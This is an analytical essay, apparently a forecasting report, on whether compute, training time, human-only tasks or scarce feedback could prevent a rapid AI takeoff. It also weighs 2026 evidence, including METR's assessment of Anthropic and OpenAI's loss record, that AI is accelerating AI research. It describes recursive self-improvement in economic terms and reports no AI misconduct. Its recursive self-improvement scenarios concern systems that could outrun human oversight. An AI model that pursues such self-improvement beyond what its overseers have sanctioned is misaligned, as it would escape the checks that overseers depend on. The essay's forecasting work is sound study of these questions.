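People who think a rapid takeoff is nearly impossible usually accept that AI will do a great deal of AI research, but they expect other bottlenecks to hold progress back, such as too little computing power for experiments, training runs that take months, tasks that only people can do, or a shortage of data. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined these bottlenecks in a note (METR, 2026). They found no overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

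A bottleneck has to be quite tight to prevent a rapid takeoff, which requires software to improve only about six times as fast as it has recently, or five times if the supply of chips keeps growing. A shortage that capped software progress at four times the recent rate would prevent a rapid takeoff, but a cap of twenty times would only make it less extreme.

### Experiments need computing power

AI research takes both thinking, to come up with ideas, and compute, to test them by training models. Once AI does the thinking, a company can have vastly more of it while its stock of chips stays the same. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace compute. If σ is zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra thinking achieves nothing without more compute. If σ is 1 or more, enough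 thinking can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra thinking helps less and less, and research effort approaches a ceiling set by the amount of compute.

Economists often describe this with the following production function:

effort = [s · C^ρ + (1 − s) · T^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

C is compute and T is thinking, both set to 1 today, and s is compute's share of research effort. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. If thinking then grows while compute stays at 1, T^ρ shrinks towards zero and research effort approaches s^(1/ρ).

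If σ is about 0.7 (ρ = −0.4) and compute's share is one half, the ceiling is (1/2)^(−2.5), or about 5.7. If the pace of progress is proportional to effort, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would make software improve less than six times as fast as today. The table shows the same calculation for other elasticities and for the 900-fold increase in thinking that Davidson and Houlden assumed in their simulation.

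| σ | ρ | Speed-up with 900 times the thinking | Ceiling with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 30 | none |
| 2.00 | 0.5 | 240 | none |

A sceptic can strengthen this argument by assuming that compute accounts for a larger share of research effort. If the share is two thirds, the ceiling falls to 2.8 at an elasticity of 0.71 and to 7.6 at 0.83.

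In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, Davidson examines the argument, which researchers at Epoch AI have also made. He doubts that elasticities estimated from manufacturing apply to AI research. Those estimates come from firms in which the ratio of workers to machines changed by modest amounts, and the argument extends the fitted curve to changes of a thousandfold or more. Hiring more factory workers also doesn't make them cleverer, whereas AI researchers could be cleverer and faster than the people they replace. They could also reorganise research around the scarce chips, for example by choosing experiments better and stopping failed ones early. Davidson also points out that the formula, taken literally, implies that at an elasticity of 0.83 an unlimited supply of "superintelligent God-like AIs" would speed up software progress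 only about thirtyfold.

The point about extending the curve is a good reason to distrust the ceiling, though the true curve could also flatten sooner than the formula predicts. The thought experiment is weaker, because nobody has reliable intuitions about what godlike researchers could do with a fixed number of chips. In the survey of five AI researchers, the average guess was a software speed-up of about 10 times. That matches an elasticity of 0.83 if compute's share is one half, or about 1 if its share is two thirds. The estimates of P(F given A) therefore already include a fairly serious compute bottleneck, and compute is a further objection only if the shortage would be worse than those researchers expected.

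### What the data from AI companies show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, compute and the rental price of chips. A company that keeps its costs down will buy more compute per employee when labour becomes expensive relative to compute, and the size of this response reveals σ:

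ln(compute per employee) = σ · ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes thinking a very good substitute for compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over the decade, and the companies responded by buying far more of it per employee.

Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments instead of compute, since researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models. Each such experiment uses more compute as models grow, so its cost rose faster than wages even though compute got cheaper. The companies kept paying for larger experiments, which suggests that people could not replace them. With this specification, they estimate σ at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that more thinking achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

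This second result is weaker than it looks because Whitfill and Wu had no separate series for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. Once the regression controls for training compute, the compute terms cancel, and the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount changed with relative prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

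The baseline estimate of σ also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough for a ceiling to appear. That would still allow a rapid takeoff in many cases, since the ceiling is around 30 even if compute's share is two thirds.

If a test using a thousandth of the compute reliably predicts the result of a full-sized one, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as fixed, but better researchers might learn to extrapolate from smaller tests, which would ease the bottleneck without more chips.

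Compute could also limit progress if better algorithms need more of it to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that much past algorithmic progress helped mainly at large scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would help only with enough additional training compute, so capability would stop rising soon after compute did. But developers may have found such algorithms because they expected to have more chips every year and looked for ways to use them. With a fixed supply, they would have a reason to look for methods that don't need more.

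The supply of chips may also grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds a year to the time it takes to build. On that assumption, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of around 2030. A takeoff within a year would then get less help from hardware, and the software speed-up it requires would rise from five towards six.

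### Training runs take time

More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but a step that depends on an earlier one still has to wait for it to finish. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

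Trammell proposes adding this limit to the standard growth models by making useful research effort depend on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time without duplicating each other's work. If that technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, an explosion happens as in the standard models. If it improves more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and in the most restrictive of Trammell's three cases, automation raises the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

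AIs that do research have an advantage here because new copies can start with everything the old ones know, but copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that one Einstein arguing with one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

Training time would prevent a rapid takeoff only if every turn of the loop included a long training run and each run brought only a limited improvement. Suppose again that effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, so that fitting three years of progress into one requires a thousandfold gain. With four training runs in the year, each new model would need 5.6 times the effective compute of the last, compared with 1.8 times at the normal pace. The required multiple rises to 32 with two runs and 1,000 with one.

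Year-long training runs would therefore be a serious obstacle, and three-month runs much less of one. Developers can also use software gains to shorten the runs. Davidson and Houlden added this to their simulation, and the results hardly changed. Some improvements don't need a full training run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several loops of different lengths, including ones in which AI fine-tunes its own weights or rewrites the software that gives the model its tools and instructions.

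### Some tasks stay with people

If people must still do part of the research, that part may limit how fast the research goes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a large set of tasks that AI gradually takes over. In this model, better technology increases both capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work each chip produces on the tasks AI already does.

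All the tasks matter, and brilliant work on some only partly makes up for slow work on others. If h is the share of tasks that only people can do, then even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort to at most

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the people could achieve alone, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, research effort can reach about 6 times the all-human level while people do half the tasks, and about 370 times once they do a tenth. If tasks can't replace each other at all, the corresponding figures are only 2 and 10.

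An explosion in this model doesn't require h to reach zero, only to shrink fast enough. Using λ and β as in Jones's equation, Tadepalli derives two conditions that must both hold:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

Here a 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by η% and reduces the human-only share by μ%. If only the first condition holds, AI becomes extremely productive at its own tasks, but the tasks left to people limit output. If only the second holds, AI can do almost everything, but a fixed number of chips must cover more and more tasks.

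To estimate how fast h is shrinking, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI succeeds at half the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work with each doubling. After attributing just under half of this progress to software, Tadepalli finds that doubling cumulative research raises the human-imposed ceiling about elevenfold, when twofold would be enough. It also raises efficiency about 2.1-fold, which is barely enough.

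Tadepalli then varied the inputs at random. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Slow efficiency gains were the only obstacle in 37%, human-only tasks the only obstacle in 7%, and both conditions failed in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out experiments, so it can't account for a shortage of compute for them. Estimates of efficiency gains also vary greatly. The lowest one Tadepalli uses counts only algorithmic gains that don't depend on scale, which came to a factor of 2.6 over eleven years. If that were the right measure, the efficiency condition would fail by a wide margin.

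The reassuring result about human tasks assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. Deciding to abandon a line of research may take an experienced scientist ten minutes, so it counts as easy in this model. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents tackled research questions from papers that people had submitted to a major AI conference but not yet published. The human researchers graded the results. The agents could build and run experiments, but they were bad at responding to feedback and didn't start again when an approach had plainly failed.

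Such failures are evidence about A more than about F given A. If people are still needed for a large part of the work, AI isn't yet doing nearly all AI research, and A hasn't happened. Someone who lowers both probabilities because AI lacks judgement is counting the same objection twice. Given A, only the last few per cent of tasks could still count against F. They could matter if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, since people who must do 20% of the work could then limit research to five times the all-human level.

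### Data and feedback from the world

Data could run short even if thinking and compute don't. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering of web text and better tasks for later training. Developers seem able to gain from filtering only once, but training tasks are easier to produce in quantity, and AI can help design them.

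A harder version of the problem is the lack of valid feedback, which Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) identify as a main obstacle in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improving agents. An agent that optimises for a faulty measure can get worse at the real task, and its errors can build up from one round to the next. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding agents and compute will bring more repetition and waste. Salvaggio notes that recent gains have come largely from training on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and code. Other kinds of feedback take time to collect. According to *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, developers learn what a system can and can't do partly by deploying it across society.

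This feedback could cap the speed of AI research only if it had to come from outside the laboratory and was necessary for getting better at research itself. Much of that work probably doesn't need outside feedback. A computer can measure whether a new algorithm trains a model with less compute, and a laboratory full of AI researchers continually produces records of successful and failed research.

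Slow feedback is a better reason to expect uneven progress. AI might make three years' progress in software and mathematics in one year while improving at medicine or management at the usual pace, and people would then disagree about whether a rapid takeoff had happened. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They also describe how it could broaden if a system built for narrow optimisation discovered algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, which would reduce the need for data in other fields.

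### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), by the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, combines many of these objections. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of other technologies. But he argues that impressive AI output brings sharply diminishing returns, that developers need exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace, and that better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. He estimates from current data that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

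Naam draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures imply a much smaller gap. They put the gain at no more than 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the threshold at 15%, so the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong to reach it.

Counting labour as only part of research effort turns their gap into Naam's. Suppose labour makes up a third of research effort and AI has made researchers two to four times as productive over sixteen points of the index. Total effort then rises by only 26% to 59%, or about 1.4% to 2.9% a point, which is 5 to 10 times below the threshold. The correction is reasonable, and Cunningham and colleagues themselves say that research speeds up less than researchers' own work does.

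On these assumptions, even full automation might not make the loop self-sustaining. If thinking stayed at a third of research effort and the return to research were 1, the loop would have about a third of the strength it needs.

But a rapid takeoff doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. Suppose software normally improves threefold a year, full automation initially makes it improve ten times as fast, and the loop is only a third as strong as it would have to be to sustain that pace. With heavy penalties for parallel work (λ = 0.3), each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Software would still make about 5.3 years of progress, at the normal rate, in the first year. Since software has supplied about half of AI progress, that comes to 2.6 years of AI progress with no new chips, or 3.1 years if the supply of chips keeps growing. If software initially improves only five times as fast,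 the totals are 1.7 and 2.2 years. Naam's argument is therefore much stronger against runaway growth than against three years of AI progress in one year, which depends mainly on the size of the initial speed-up.

The loop may also be stronger than Naam estimates. He puts it 5 to 10 times below the threshold, where self-improvement would add only about 11% to 25% to the progress that comes from growing budgets and staff. METR estimated in November 2026, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen by two years' worth in one year and that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the acceleration. If that is roughly right, the boost is already larger than Naam's estimate implies.

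### Which bottlenecks would prevent a rapid takeoff

Only a few of these conditions would keep the speed-up below five or six for a whole year after AI takes over the research. A shortage of compute would do so if the elasticity is about 0.7 or lower, and this threshold is somewhat higher if compute makes up most of research effort. Algorithms that stop improving when training compute stops growing would also do so, as would training runs that developers can't shorten below about a year. A fixed share of tasks left to humans would have the same effect if those tasks can't be skipped or sped up, though in that case A may not have happened either.

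Waiting for AI to take over the remaining human tasks delays a takeoff but doesn't make it slower once it starts. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes a similar long delay, in which AI systems that reason quickly but learn slowly might arrive between 2028 and 2032 and then invent nothing fundamentally new until the 2040s. If this is convincing, a takeoff before 2035 is much less likely, but the probability of one this century barely changes.

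Slow feedback from the world and limits on parallel work mostly restrict how far or how broadly a takeoff goes. They rule out infinite growth, and perhaps a decade of progress in a year, far more easily than they rule out three years of progress in a year.

Someone who starts with P(F given A) at one third would have to be at least 70% sure that one of the preventing conditions holds for bottlenecks alone to bring it below 10%. Someone who starts at two thirds would have to be 85% sure. In both cases, the bottlenecks must go beyond the allowance that researchers have already made for scarce compute. The best direct measurement of the most important condition is based on 27 observations, and its results are opposite depending on whether one counts compute or experiments.

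## Reading the evidence of faster AI research in 2026

Until 2026, most estimates of takeoff speed came from models that depended on guesses. That autumn, Anthropic let outside researchers study its internal data, and OpenAI and Anthropic published records of their own progress. These sources leave little doubt that AI research had sped up. It is less clear how much of the speed-up AI caused and whether the pace will keep rising.

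### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November and surprised many forecasters.

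METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is that scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

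Anthropic's year falls short of the three years' worth of progress that a rapid takeoff requires, though the top of the interval comes close. AI was also not yet doing nearly all of the research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

How close this is to a rapid takeoff depends on which period counts as "recent". Epoch AI found that the best score on the public version of the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, so three years of progress is either about 24 points or about 45. The later pace is the better yardstick, because by the earlier one the field would already have been more than halfway to a rapid takeoff in 2024, when AI did hardly any AI research.

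The figure of 1.9 depends on the method. METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the scores in other ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

The estimated acceleration also depends heavily on Claude Mythos, a family of models larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. Internal models make that reading hard to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a jump and a change of pace could both have happened. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph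 without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the scores quite well. On that reading, the lasting acceleration is closer to 1.6 than to 2.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. According to dprkay, two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes named hiring as a leading factor, and one favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

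Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers. Bot Mutiny lists what the public cannot see, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it is not conclusive. But the redactions still matter a great deal for estimating P(F given A). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That conclusion bears directly on F, and outsiders cannot check the analysis behind it.

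There are other reasons for some caution about METR's independence, though none is very strong. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, for the Associated Press) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it examines. But it depends on those companies for access. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

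Anthropic has conflicting incentives when it reports how much AI is speeding up its research. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress attracts investors. But its safety policy imposes obligations once progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that Anthropic conceded in the private version of that report that a factor of 2 was plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

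METR's second report of 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers that August document. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So in August, at least, Anthropic's public account of its own acceleration was on the low side.

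### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the figure at perhaps tenfold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The inference has three steps:

1. If training compute kept growing at its old pace, better algorithms must account for all of the extra growth in effective compute. Suppose that algorithms used to supply a share m of progress. To double the total, they must improve 1 + 1/m times as fast, which is 3 times if m is one half and 2.5 times if m is two thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
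2. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, and that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × compute). If compute for experiments did not speed up, labour has to grow by the square of the acceleration, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10.

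Cotra compares the speedup to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. This is different from each researcher having the output of a team of ten, since people on a team get in each other's way. Hiring probably could not have produced the same effect.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer changes a lot with the assumptions. The table starts from the upper end of step 2 and changes one assumption at a time.

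| Assumption | Labour speed-up needed, before step 3 |
|---|---|
| Progress doubled because of AI; algorithms supplied half of earlier progress; labour is half of research effort | 9 |
| AI caused only 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration | 6 |
| Progress rose only 1.4-fold, all because of AI | 3 |
| Algorithms supplied four fifths of earlier progress | 5 |
| Labour is two thirds of research effort | 5 |
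| Labour is one third of research effort | 27 |
| Elasticity of substitution is 0.71 instead of 1 | 22 |
| Elasticity of substitution is 0.5 | impossible |

Some evidence supports giving algorithms a larger share. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan has seen the figures that METR could not publish. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high. If algorithms already supplied most of the progress, they needed a smaller speed-up to double the total. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with experiments needing a lot of it.

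The bottom row of the table bears on the argument about scarce compute. An elasticity of 0.5 caps the acceleration at twofold, and a threefold acceleration from labour alone would require an elasticity above about 0.61. Davidson (2026) similarly concludes in *Updates from METR report* that the speed-up rules out the strongest bottleneck views economists have held, but that compute could still become a serious constraint a little later. An elasticity of about 0.7 would still be low enough to prevent a rapid takeoff, so the 2026 evidence rules out only part of the range of elasticities that would support the sceptics.

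Other evidence on the speed-up of researchers gives lower numbers. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculates from this that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents must have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey about AI tools estimated that the value of their own work had changed by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. They reported a threefold change in speed, and expected the gain in value to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

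These figures date from the spring and mostly concern weaker models, so they don't contradict a tenfold gain by October. As a check, Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of a gain of about twelvefold from internal models. This is weak confirmation, because in May METR (2026) rejected similar evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier research on how badly people estimate their own gains. A speed-up between threefold and tenfold seems more defensible than the single figure.

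### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the earlier stage of training in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and a perfect predictor would score zero. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that progress on this measure is the key to understanding progress in AI generally. The post was the first to make OpenAI's loss record public.

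*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) records a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

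Sevenfold is a poor estimate of how much research sped up, because OpenAI's pretraining had stalled for most of the earlier period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Log-perplexity fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which Epoch AI dates a year apart. The pace of 2026 is only about twice as fast as the pace between those two models.

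*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, explains the break without assuming that AI sped up the research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could have solved its pretraining problems, then applied two years of ordinary human research and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, and that seems right. If it is correct, the steep fall should end once the accumulated research and computing power run out.

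The measurements have some weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The sample of code is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Kaplan emphasises that loss also leaves out everything a model learns during the later reinforcement learning stage.

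Two broader measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar index called MCI, stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss record departed from it, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers hypothesised that this happened because models differ in how well they use additional output, so a better predictor may not gain as much from long reasoning. Until someone tests this, the loss record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining recovered but weak evidence that its models are becoming more useful at a faster rate.

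### An earlier doubling without AI researchers

The pace of AI progress had doubled before AI could do much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures in April: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves to earlier results only and compared how well they predicted the following six months. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a fixed date.

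Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. This is what we would expect from a single change of method followed by steady progress. But several accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so the test could not determine the future growth rate.

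WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on this setting in recent training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), uses this history to challenge METR's explanation. In 2024 OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast, and because OpenAI led the field, the whole frontier seemed to accelerate. Anthropic's models did not speed up then. They did so in late 2025, by about the same factor. If AI assistance had produced a second doubling on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did before 2024, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale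 reasoning training a year late.

This account would also explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when all developers are included, because the comparison period then contains OpenAI's faster progress. METR could only rebut it with the redacted evidence about what was driving progress in October 2026. METR already accepts that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, so the disagreement is about why the pace has stayed high. An outsider who cannot see the redacted evidence should probably credit AI with less than the full 80%, perhaps closer to half, with wide uncertainty.

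### Problems with the scale and the tasks

A capability index has no natural unit, so nobody knows whether going from 140 to 150 is as large an improvement as going from 130 to 140. Stretching the upper part of the scale would turn steady progress into acceleration, and compressing it would do the reverse, without changing how the models rank.

To compute AECI, Anthropic combines results for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the index. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on AECI and on the public index are not directly comparable. dprkay adds that such indices may tend to produce straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do.

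Effective compute partly solves the problem by giving the points a meaning outside the index. If each doubling of effective compute is worth about 4.5 points, the pace of 15 points a year since April 2024 corresponds to tenfold annual growth in effective compute, and the earlier pace of 8 points a year to about 3.4-fold growth. Measured in doublings per year, the two rates keep the same ratio as long as every doubling is worth the same number of points. That assumption is less safe when developers change how they train models, as they did in 2024.

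Another objection is that benchmarks mostly contain well-specified tasks, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. These are also the easiest tasks to train on. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress on abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR likewise limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

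This objection is much stronger against a broad takeoff than against a narrow one. Much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, so faster progress on such tasks should speed up the next round of research. Benchmarks are worst at measuring the parts of research that matter most for F, such as choosing which problem to work on. Saturation, where the best models answer nearly every question correctly, can cause the opposite error by hiding further gains. METR saw increasing saturation in Anthropic's benchmarks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are also becoming harder to measure.

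### A one-off doubling or compounding acceleration

The estimate of 1.9 compares two average rates of progress, so it doesn't show whether progress is still accelerating. A new training method that doubled the pace once could produce this estimate, and so could a compounding loop that keeps raising the pace.

Davidson splits the loop into three links and considers how much the METR result strengthens each. The link from more capable AI to more research labour now looks much stronger than Davidson had thought. The link from labour to total research effort looks somewhat stronger, since compute did not prevent the first doubling. The link from effort back to capability looks only slightly stronger. Davidson concludes that full automation is probably closer than expected, but becomes only moderately more confident that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Even without compounding, Davidson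 expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which would be at or just below the threshold for a rapid takeoff.

Even a tenfold speed-up of researchers would not show that the loop sustains itself. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, that requires each point on the Epoch index to raise research effort by about 15%. A tenfold gain spread over the sixteen points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 would raise labour by 15.5% a point. But if labour is half of research effort, as Cotra assumes, effort would rise by only about 7.5% a point, half of what is needed. Spreading the gain over more points, to allow for the stronger internal models of October, would lower the figure further, though recent points may be worth more than the average.

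The next two years of scores should settle much of the question. The table shows cumulative progress for three possibilities, each starting at twice the old pace. Progress is measured in years at the old pace.

| Months from now | Pace falls back to normal | Pace stays doubled | Pace doubles again every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 18 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
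| 24 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.7 |

Six months is too short to distinguish a steady doubled pace from a compounding one. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, AECI is rising by about 29 points a year, so the two paths would differ by less than 3 points after six months. Versions of what appears to be the same model already differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. After a year the paths would differ by about 13 points, which should be visible. By then, though, the compounding path would be close to a rapid takeoff. Its first twelve months would contain 2.9 years of progress, and a twelve-month period starting three weeks later would contain three.

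Other data could give an earlier answer. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI has already had its one-off gain from reasoning models, so a second clear break in its capability scores would be strong evidence that AI assistance was the cause. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly again, and stored-up research could not easily explain a continued decline of 0.156 a year through several new base models. Counts of real discoveries would avoid the problem of arbitrary scales. In METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush look for acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

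The most direct test would measure the loop itself. Anthropic could randomly assign research tasks to teams with its newest model or the previous one, and record the percentage speedup from the newer model per point of difference on the index. If that percentage rises from one generation to the next, the loop is getting stronger, regardless of the benchmark trend that quarter. Such trials, combined with figures for algorithmic progress at fixed compute, would give an outsider most of what they need to estimate P(F given A). Anthropic already has estimates of algorithmic progress, but they are among the evidence it redacted.

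## Estimating whether one developer would be alone in front

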